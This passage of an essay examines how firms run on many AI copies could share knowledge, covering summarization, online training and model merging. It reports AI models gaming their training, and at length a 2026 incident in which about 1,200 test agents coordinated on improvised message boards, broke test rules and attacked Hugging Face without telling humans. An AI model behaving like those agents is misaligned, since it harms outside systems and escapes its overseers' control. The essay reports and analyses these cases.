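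*ρ* = (*σ*² + *γν*²) / (*σ*² + *ν*²).

If each copy has its own source, and the errors in the sources are independent, *σ*² drops out of the numerator. Suppose that both kinds of error are equally large and *γ* is 0.5. With one source, *ρ* is 0.75 and a thousand copies count as 1.3. With a thousand sources, *ρ* is 0.25 and they count as 4. Different surroundings therefore triple the effective number, but it is still far below a thousand. Even an effective number of 91 would require *γ* to be as low as 0.02. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* estimated *γ* from one model's repeated readings and found a real ceiling of this kind on the effective number.

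The objection therefore holds for what the copies know, but only partly for how they judge it. A copy at the loading dock can usefully report the crushed pallet even if no other copy sees it. But when a thousand copies judge whether a drop in sales is a passing dip or the start of a decline, they may all lean the same way, even if each has its own sales records.

Local evidence can also disappear when copies report only their conclusions. Suppose head office sends three copies the same favourable report on a supplier, which puts the odds that the supplier is reliable at 4 to 1, or 80%. Each copy then finds a separate piece of unfavourable evidence that halves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, so all three vote to keep the supplier. But together, the three pieces of evidence halve the odds three times, to 1 to 2, or 33%. The copies agree on the wrong choice because they all relied on the same report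 and none of them knew what the others had found.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) explains that a reader can combine the copies' probabilities correctly by counting their shared information only once, if their private observations are independent given the true answer and the shared information. In the example, a reader can do this with the three reports of 67% if it also knows that all three copies started from 80%. It couldn't do this with three bare votes, which are all that the agents in De Marzo's experiment could exchange.

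## A firm staffed by copies that report back what they learn

Copies that report only their conclusions leave out much of what they learned. In one proposed design for an AI company, every copy also reports back its knowledge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described this design in January 2025 in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later founded a startup that aims to automate all work. He presented it as loose speculation and was 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

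### One executive in every job

Patel's example is Google under an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, and knows the company mainly through filtered reports and dashboards. Copies of "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers. They would plan every product, review every code change, answer every customer and handle every negotiation. A central version, "mega-Sundar", would keep sending out specialized copies and reabsorbing what they learned. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central version. It could then, for example, simulate how regulators would respond to a takeover and compare a thousand other strategies.

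Part of this proposal is the many-copies reply, since the copy in a negotiation hears what the supplier says and can answer immediately. But Patel also wants everything to flow "from a single coherent vision". The copies start with that vision in their weights, and the central version revises it as their reports come in. The design therefore keeps a central planner and is meant to give it the local knowledge it lacks, through agents that think as it does and tell it everything. Whether this answers the situated critique depends on how much of the copies' knowledge reaches the central version, and how soon.

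Patel writes that AI Sundar's bandwidth is limited only by the number of chips. This is true of all the copies together but not of any single copy, because adding chips lets more contexts run in parallel but doesn't create one context that holds everything. Simulating a takeover helps the centre draw better conclusions from the facts it already has, but it adds no new ones, and the existing facts may be out of date.

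In a later Dwarkesh Podcast conversation, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu suggested an even more centralized firm. People have to observe and think in the same place, he argued, but an AI firm could keep only sensors on site and do the thinking centrally with much larger models. Erdil guessed that central planning would still probably not be optimal. Besiroglu added that a bigger economy is also more complex, so the planner has more to process. Patel gave the example that today's Apple might be able to plan the economy of ancient Uruk but couldn't plan today's world economy.

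### A test from outside the firm

Patel doesn't think a firm like this should rely on its own plans alone. He takes the argument from Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That is one yes or no for billions of decisions, so nobody can tell which of them were mistakes. Firms therefore rely on faster internal measures, such as the number of daily users, but a firm may meet all its targets and still lose money. Bankruptcy is a slow and crude test, but a firm can't keep passing it just by choosing flattering measures.

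Branwen describes this as two nested processes. The inner one learns fast but may learn the wrong things, and the slower outer one eventually removes firms where that happens. DeepMind used the same structure to train 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. During a match, agents learned from points they received for actions such as taking a flag. An agent could collect many points and still make its team lose, so between matches a second process replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones.

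Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Branwen argues that human firms lack replication, because nobody can copy a company's culture into a new company. Patel expects AI firms to have it, since they could copy whole teams exactly. But a single vision reduces variation. If every department works from the same theory of what customers want, the firm can't tell from its profits whether a different theory would have done better. Patel considers giving departments more money and computing power when they perform well. The firm would learn from this only if the departments were free to try different things.

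The outside test also weakens as the firm grows, because a firm that absorbed its competitors could no longer lose customers to them. This is one reason Patel doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable. He also expects shareholders to have more trouble supervising an AI executive, because it would have almost complete information about the company while they would have as little as they do now.

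### Ten billion tokens a day

Suppose 10,000 copies each produce a million tokens a day, for a total of ten billion. If each copy shortens its record of the day to 10,000 tokens, the records still total 100 million tokens, which is 100 times what a model with a million-token context can hold. To fit all the records into one such context, each copy would have to describe its day in 100 tokens, or about 75 words.

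The firm could add a layer of 100 readers. Each would take in 10,000 tokens from each of 100 copies and shorten the combined text a further hundredfold, so that the centre received a million tokens in total. But these readers would be middle managers, and Patel wanted to get rid of middle managers' filtered reports. The readers would be faster than human managers and share the executive's weights, but they would still have to guess which details the centre will need.

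Copies might pass each other their internal numerical states instead of text, which Patel thinks would practically end miscommunication. The receiver would still have to process what it received. In a footnote, Patel also considers the opposite view, that having to compress a message into words usefully makes the sender work out the point.

### Written summaries

Written summaries are the quickest way for copies to share what they learn with the firm, because one copy can write a summary in minutes and another can use it immediately. Anthropic sells a service called "dreaming" that does this, which SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts with the usual practice of condensing one agent's conversation. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the service runs in the background, reads existing notes and up to 100 past sessions, and writes a new set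 of notes without duplicates or outdated entries. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that this can reveal patterns no single agent would notice, such as a mistake that many agents keep making. If each of the 10,000 copies had one session per day, the firm would need at least 100 such jobs daily and a way to combine the resulting sets of notes.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what summaries leave out. When an agent on a long job is about to fill its context, the software has it summarize the work so far and continue from the summary alone. In one task, agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet, or basing their version on the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real programming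 sessions, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

Yet summarizing early or late made no clear difference to the scores of the two models with million-token contexts that compacted often enough to test. Their unfinished programs were saved in files, so the agents could reread most of what a summary had dropped, but the rules existed only in the context. A firm's sales figures would likewise stay in a database even if a summary left them out. But if a landlord mentioned in passing that he might accept a lower rent in January, his remark would exist only in the context of the copy that heard it, and that copy could easily leave it out of a report about this month's rent.

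Repeated summarizing can also lose useful details. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one detail, a customer's favourite skincare brand, through a summary that software rewrote after every session. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words, and the brand had moved to 93% of the way through. The software then began cutting text from the end to keep the summary within its limit. By session 35 it had cut the brand because of its position, although the detail was as true and useful as before.

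The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that kept notes on how to operate a set of everyday apps and rewrote all the notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the model succeeded on 66.7% of tasks. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and success fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the single text with separate numbered entries, each with a count of how often it has helped or done harm. An ordinary program adds new entries without changing the old ones, so many agents can contribute at once. This preserves the details, but the collection keeps growing, and eventually each copy has to search it instead of reading it all.

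### Training on what the copies did

A developer can also use records of the copies' work to adjust the weights themselves. The lesson then reaches every copy without taking up any context. Cursor does this with the models in its code editor, and its earlier version shows what happens to the details. A model called Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In a simplified version of the scoring that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, set out, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, its expected score is

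0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so training teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor's model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company could release a new version and collect data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But a programmer may have rejected a suggestion because it was wrong, because it broke one of her employer's rules, or because she was in a hurry, and each rejection gets the same reward of −0.25. The model doesn't learn the reason unless the same pattern recurs often enough.

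By 2026 Cursor was training Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software turns the users' responses into scores.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to make well-scored behaviour more likely.
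4. The new version takes a set of tests, and if it has not become clearly worse at anything, it replaces the old one.

In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day. This cycle is the closest working example of Patel's reabsorption, and it is much faster than Waymo's corrections, which took weeks.

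A five-hour cycle needs feedback that arrives within five hours. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a firm may not know for years whether it signed a good lease. Old records are of limited use because this kind of training works best on data from the version being trained. If Patel's firm updated its copies every five hours, they would go through more than 400 versions between quarterly profit figures. Nearly all their learning would have to come from internal measures, which Branwen warns can go wrong.

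Cursor's model Composer has already learned to game its training. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught both habits and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to notice, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. In a firm, a copy might similarly learn to avoid recording negotiations it expects to lose, and no customer would be in a position to complain about the missing records.

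### Merging separately trained copies

Patel calls the return of the copies a "merge", and models can be merged literally. Several specialists start as copies of one base model, and each trains on its own experience. For every weight, a program calculates how much each specialist has changed from the base, averages these changes, scales the average, and adds it to the base. This arithmetic takes far less compute than training, but it can only be done after the specialists finish training, which can take hours or weeks.

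This works well for compatible skills. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models, each combining up to nine specialists in fields such as algebra, physics and programming. On average, the merged model's prediction error followed

*L*∞ + *A*/(*k* + *b*),

where *k* is the number of specialists, *L*∞ is a floor that adding more specialists can't lower, and *A* and *b* are constants for a given size of model. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six specialists. Larger models had a lower floor and were easier to merge. The results came close to those of training one model on all the fields together.

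The formula gives little reason to merge 10,000 copies, since the last several thousand would add almost nothing to the average result. Those copies might still hold facts that matter a great deal in one place, but averaging dilutes such facts. If only one copy out of 10,000 has changed a certain weight, the average contains a ten-thousandth of its change. The program could multiply the average change by 10,000 to restore it, but this would also multiply the other copies' unwanted changes. If these are independent and equally large, their combined effect is √10,000, or 100, times that of a single copy.

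Merging can also damage skills that all the specialists have. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a mathematics specialist with a programming specialist. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| | School maths | Harder maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Programming specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
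| Plain merge of the two | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Repaired merge | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

Both specialists were good at school mathematics, but the plain merge was bad at it. The repair averages the changes, then shrinks or removes the averaged changes that are small compared with the disagreement between the specialists. This restored the skill at school mathematics, but the repaired model still solved far fewer of the harder mathematics problems than either specialist.

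Seven of the 22 merges that Lee and colleagues studied were destructive in this way. A score computed from the weights before merging flagged five of the seven and raised no false alarms. The researchers then predicted the outcomes of 14 more merges and got 12 right.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, discussed Patel's idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025. He asked whether an AI with extra computing power should make itself more capable or send a copy to learn something on the other side of the planet. He found the second option attractive but wasn't sure that a copy could be reincorporated after learning something very new. Its knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals and change the mind that absorbed it. "You can lose your mind this way", he said, and he expected "corruption" to become a big concern.

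This objection covers two different dangers. One is that an honest copy has changed too much to be merged back in. The merging results support this, and they suggest that a copy may become harder to merge the more it learns in the field. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. Their warning score for the pair grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training, so four times the training about doubled it. Further training at a higher learning rate made each copy better in its own field, but made merging them by plain averaging destructive.

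Other studies also found problems with merging, but they don't show that these problems are unsolvable. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which specialists trained well past their own best point made the merged model worse. Hitit (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged models whose training overlapped or conflicted, as it would for copies with similar jobs in one firm. Most methods designed to reduce interference brought no notable improvement over the base model. However, *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) found that specialists merge better if each first learns to behave like the base model on tasks outside its own field.

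The other danger is that a copy brings back a hidden goal, either its own or one that an outsider planted. The merging experiments can't settle this, because they measured ability, not goals. Lee and colleagues' warning score measures disagreement between the copies, so it is zero if they have all changed in the same way, however harmful the change. Copies with the same weights and the same scoring system are likely to pick up the same bad habits, as Composer's did.

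Unlike a person, an AI can be restored from a backup. Dreaming leaves the original notes intact, and Cursor tests each new version before releasing it. Anthropic's shared stores of notes can also give different agents different access rights, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, so a firm could let a copy in the field read the common notes but not change them. Sutton's "destruction" is therefore usually reversible if somebody notices the fault. The firm can delete one bad note and keep the rest, but a training update mixes good and bad lessons from billions of tokens, so going back to the old version discards both.

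Sutton's argument allows for AI that keeps learning after release, and he has since co-founded Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He objects to assuming that one mind can safely absorb what another has learned. Cursor's results suggest that this can be done in small steps with tests in between, but absorbing everything that 30,000 copies know would be a much larger step.

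### When the decisions follow the knowledge

If reporting works well, the firm has less reason to let the copies decide, because headquarters then has the local knowledge and can also direct all the sites together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make knowledge transferable, including skills hidden in records of experts' work and patterns that no person could list. Their example from before modern AI is Walmart, which began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its system was producing restocking orders for each store, and central managers decided what every store would carry and how much.

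A copy's observations are already data when they reach its context, whereas a human shopkeeper's knowledge is partly hunches that she can't put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect knowledge like the copy's to move, so the copies in Patel's firm could end up like the managers of Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose job, the company's co-founder said, was to carry out the plan and not to make it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions under which decisions stay local even if AI is very capable. Some situations are so rare that there is little data on them, and some customers' tastes are too unusual to predict. Local judgement is worth more in turbulent times, when quick reactions matter. The law may require a licensed person or a human overseer to make certain decisions.

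In a firm of copies, knowledge of rare cases may be harder to centralise than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, because every method of sending it to the centre handles it badly. A summary is likely to omit a fact whose importance isn't yet clear, training on live use needs large batches of similar cases, and merging dilutes whatever only one copy has learned. The centre could ask the copy directly, but only if it knew there was something to ask about. In the grocery business, the copy in the shop would therefore still deal with the failing freezer, while the centre can take over choosing the products and deciding the total to buy.

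Cheaper computing won't necessarily shift this balance towards the centre, because the chips that let mega-Sundar read more can also run more copies, which produce more for it to read. If a firm with ten times the computing power runs ten times as many copies and does ten times as much central reading, the centre still takes in the same fraction of what happens.

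## About 1,200 agents that organized themselves in July 2026

In Patel's firm, somebody decides in advance how and to whom the copies will report. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI organized themselves, although OpenAI meant each of them to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

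The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym. Each one received a program with a known flaw and had to break into it using only that flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing grade. About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

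On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where it could leave text that other agents would see, and asked for ideas. Others replied, and the place became a message board.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | One agent starts the main message board |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, morning | The founder of the board hands its work to an agent with a larger budget |
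| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large fraction of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They broke the rules of the test and entered outside systems without permission.

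OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July. Two days later, agents started two new ones about five hours apart, and the founder of the larger board didn't know about the smaller one. Copies in the same position had the same idea independently, so no other agent had to tell them that they could send messages.

### How a finding reached the other agents

The messages were short strings of abbreviations that a human can hardly follow. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the same model was working on similar tasks. Some knowledge, such as Pengi's category for the bee that is chasing it now, is useless elsewhere until somebody translates it, but this is a smaller problem when the reader thinks like the writer.

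Agents still had to share a finding in a form that others could use. In one line of work, at least three agents seem to have discovered a working technique before the agent whose version spread. One of the three stopped running seconds after it succeeded, and the other two apparently never posted instructions that anyone could follow. The later agent posted everything others needed to repeat the result.

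It also helped when a second agent confirmed a result. Early on 11 July, one agent made a breakthrough against Hugging Face, and another reproduced it and posted the reproduction. Among agents that had already been on the board for some hours, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% that day.

The board soon became too long to read. By the evening of 9 July, the list of entries alone took up 14 megabytes, or at least three million tokens by a rough count. One agent made a personal mailbox to make replies easier to find, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first mailbox, and this time others copied it. By 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes, according to Wijk and colleagues. The agents found this partial remedy themselves within two days, whereas Qi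 and colleagues had to design a search tool to keep their agents from reading everything.

### Leaders that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger remaining budget. The founder decided that this agent could take over the research and posted its own notes for the newcomer. The successor concluded that it should delegate, and it directed hundreds of agents in several projects, all aimed at getting a passing grade for impossible tasks. In a short summary with the same title as the full account, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the successor orchestrated "a significant fraction" of this research.

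The successor sent about 20% of all assignments on the board at first, but only about 5% by 11 July, when others had become more active. Its share was roughly 10% over the whole time it was active. Its influence extended beyond the agents it assigned work to directly, because they often passed on parts of their tasks. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that started with the successor. This pattern of delegation resembles the tree of planners and subplanners that Cursor deliberately built after its equal agents had avoided difficult tasks.

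Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. One of the most important of them became a coordinator after making its own breakthrough. The successor sent some assignments related to the attack, but seems to have lost interest when it produced nothing useful for the successor's own projects.

*NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, from the newsletter Policy Tensor (2026), discusses how hierarchy could emerge in "essentially a flat world" and calls the result a "Big Man polity". Anthropologists use "big man" for a leader who holds no office and depends on persuasion and favours. The comparison fits, since no agent on the board could force another to do anything. But the world was not quite flat. Although the agents had almost the same abilities, OpenAI had given them different budgets, and it made sense to leave a long project with an agent that would still be running in three days. The successor also had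 the founder's notes. Both advantages came from its circumstances, so another copy in the same position might well have led in much the same way.

Most agents also did not wait for orders. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 wanted to learn about the grading, while only 25 were acting on an assignment or an agreed division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, the agents shared an aim mainly because their tasks were similar, and the leaders only directed work that the agents were already willing to do.

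### Accepting a loss to inform the others

Some experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its own task, while any benefit went to the other agents. Copies acting only on their own situations would have no reason to try such experiments, so the many-copies reply alone can't explain them.

Other agents supplied the reason on the board. The successor assigned some long-running agents to look for recruits with little budget left. Volunteering makes sense if one counts the whole group's results. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment that would end its run has a 1% chance of showing 300 others how to pass. On average, the group would lose 0.05 passes and gain 3. But OpenAI graded each agent separately, so the volunteer would get none of the gain.

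Agents volunteered anyway, though some hesitated. One promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had already lost its own chance and that the result would help hundreds. It seems to have gone ahead. A different agent still had a very large budget and wondered whether giving that up was worthwhile, but others persuaded it. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it, then estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit and cancelled minutes before the end.

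The group learned from some of these losses. On 9 July, an agent announced a risky test and then stopped posting. Within about ten minutes, others concluded that it was permanently gone and warned everybody not to repeat the test. That evening, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, and another agent told the rest to abandon the experiment it thought had caused this. Copies can use a board to avoid repeating one copy's failure, but only if they don't all run the same experiment before the news reaches them.

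At least one agent recognized that what another agent was doing was malicious and refused to join the attack. Another limited what it would do to Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured with meaningless letters may also have played a part here, where the choice had consequences. No agent alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

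### Days of work on a false belief

Within hours of the first message, the agents had a general way to produce answers that would have passed. They believed that the grader would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had reached the answer by a forbidden route, so they did not rely on this method. OpenAI's grader did not check for this, so an agent could have submitted its answer and received full marks.

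The belief was reasonable, because the instructions warned that other approaches would fail and the published paper on the test gave the agents the impression that a grader would check. The agents had the same weights and read the same paper, so their errors were correlated, and asking more copies would not have exposed the mistake. Agents then passed the belief on through the board as established fact. The founder told its successor that the grading was strict, and the successor built its projects around that. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board concerned ways around a check that did not exist. The main purpose of the attack was also to learn more about the grading.

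Agents that had seen a forbidden answer considered themselves already disqualified, so they thought they had little to lose by giving up their runs. But most could probably have passed by submitting that answer. If the 300 agents in the example could already pass, the expected gain of 3 passes disappears, and the volunteer gives up a nearly certain pass instead of a 5% chance.

The agents did use the board to correct other mistakes. They noticed that their working environments sometimes restarted and first blamed a shortage of memory. After more restarts, agents in different environments reported that theirs had happened with plenty of memory free, and the explanation lost support. One agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, and others pointed out that the time had passed without one. Being in separate environments helped because each agent could check the claims against its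 own observations.

None of the agents could observe the grading, because it happened only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped running. The agents realized they needed somebody to find out whether a submission had passed and tried to arrange this, but they don't seem to have succeeded by 13 July. OpenAI's staff knew the results, which were the most important information, and the agents could not have learned them by placing more copies among the test programs.

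### Holds, vetoes and a forty-second deadline

The agents' beliefs about the grading were compatible, but their actions often conflicted. The successor complained of too many duplicate efforts, and agents sometimes changed files that others were using. To prevent this, the agents developed conventions that let any of them claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal.

In one case these worked well. A team had agreed that only one member, B, would write to a shared store, but the team's file disappeared from it and B did not respond. Another member, D, had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked at what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later thanked D and left the file alone. The team had faced the choice Gilbert and Lynch describe, between waiting for the designated writer and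 acting without it, and found a sensible compromise.

Another agent invited vetoes on a higher-stakes proposal but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody answered in time, so it went ahead. Both agents followed the same convention, but the outcome depended on whether the others had a realistic chance to read the message. In a third case, an agent asked others to hold off, then found that somebody had overwritten its work.

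Anyone could post on the board under any name, which also caused trouble. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted as another one and set off an action nobody wanted. Within about half an hour, an agent introduced cryptographic signatures, which let readers confirm that two messages came from the same agent. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

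### What the incident adds to the many-copies reply

Each agent knew its own task, surroundings and remaining budget, and decided for itself whether to accept an assignment. The incident therefore meets the reply's main condition, that the copies with local knowledge make the decisions. It also partly fills the gap that the four premises leave, because the copies, without an outside designer, developed ways to divide work, pass on results and ask one another for sacrifices.

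The agents also changed the goal, which the TERMES robots could not do. They recognized that their tasks were impossible as set and looked for another way to pass. A defender of the reply needs agents to be this flexible, but here the flexibility also led them to do things nobody had authorized.

Cooperation was easy because a general way to pass would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent's success would have taken nothing from the others. Copies that make purchases from one company's shared budget don't have this advantage. The agents had their worst conflicts where they shared something that only one of them could safely change.

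The cooperation may also have been less spontaneous than it looks. OpenAI did not assign these agents to cooperate, but an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that their training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which may have taught them how. Similar models had been setting up improvised boards since at least May.

It is also unclear how much the organization achieved. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached some milestones that a single very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached, partly because a lone agent can't run an experiment that ends its own run and then use the result. But the agents did not reach their main aim by 13 July, and much of the coordination may have distracted them. Nobody ran the same agents with the same amount of computing but no board, so there is no comparison like those in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

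The incident also doesn't show whether the network could have survived without its leaders. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early 12 July, and activity fell sharply. But a large fraction of the other agents stopped at the same time, probably because something external ended their runs. The attack had also not been producing the intended results.

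### Six days with the records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

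The roughly 285 transcripts available on the investigators' second visit contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of all activity on the board. As a check, the investigators picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for their origins, and found the exact action behind each of 93 of them.

A more serious limitation is that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents in the incident were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part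 in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The general story is well supported, because the investigators read many messages themselves and could trace them to the agents that wrote them. Figures that depend on an AI's judgement of what a message meant, such as the successor's 10% share of assignments, are much less certain.

### Tribe, tool or stored culture

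Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents were a tribe, not a swarm. Members of a swarm respond to their neighbours, as ants and the Kilobots do, while a tribe has shared norms, members who make sacrifices for it, and lasting institutions. Morris sees all three in the agents' holds and vetoes, risky experiments and signatures. The agents did read public messages and follow leaders, so "swarm" is a poor description. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted the signatures, which supports the point about lasting institutions. But the norms were only a few days old, and agents often ignored them. Morris also writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. In the records, the agents used words such as "peers" and "collective", but that is weak evidence for this claim.

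Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, interprets the agents' breakout as obedience, though others see it as rebellion. On this view, the agents had no goals of their own and broke out of their confinement to better serve an assigned goal, so the people who set that goal remain responsible. This explains why so many agents pursued the same goal without discussing it. It is less convincing for the volunteers, which gave up their own tasks to help other agents with theirs and so were not simply doing what they were told.

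Shalizi and Farrell (2026) offer a different explanation in their title, *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. Vetoes, mailboxes and signed messages are ordinary tools of human organizations, and the model's training text described all of them. If the agents were acting out what they had learned from people, it is less surprising that they built institutions in days, or that two of them separately invented the mailbox. The incident would then also be weak evidence about whether copies could devise a form of organization that people have never tried.

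Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, compares the incident with Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which can think by itself. The comparison is useful for asking what a group can do that its members can't. But unlike Minsky's processes, each of these agents could reason, plan and write programs on its own.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) argue that making models well behaved one at a time is not enough, because safety will depend on the world that agents share. One episode on the board supports this. An agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Unlike the agent that refused to join the attack, which kept only itself out of it, the agent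 that vetoed the email changed what another agent did.
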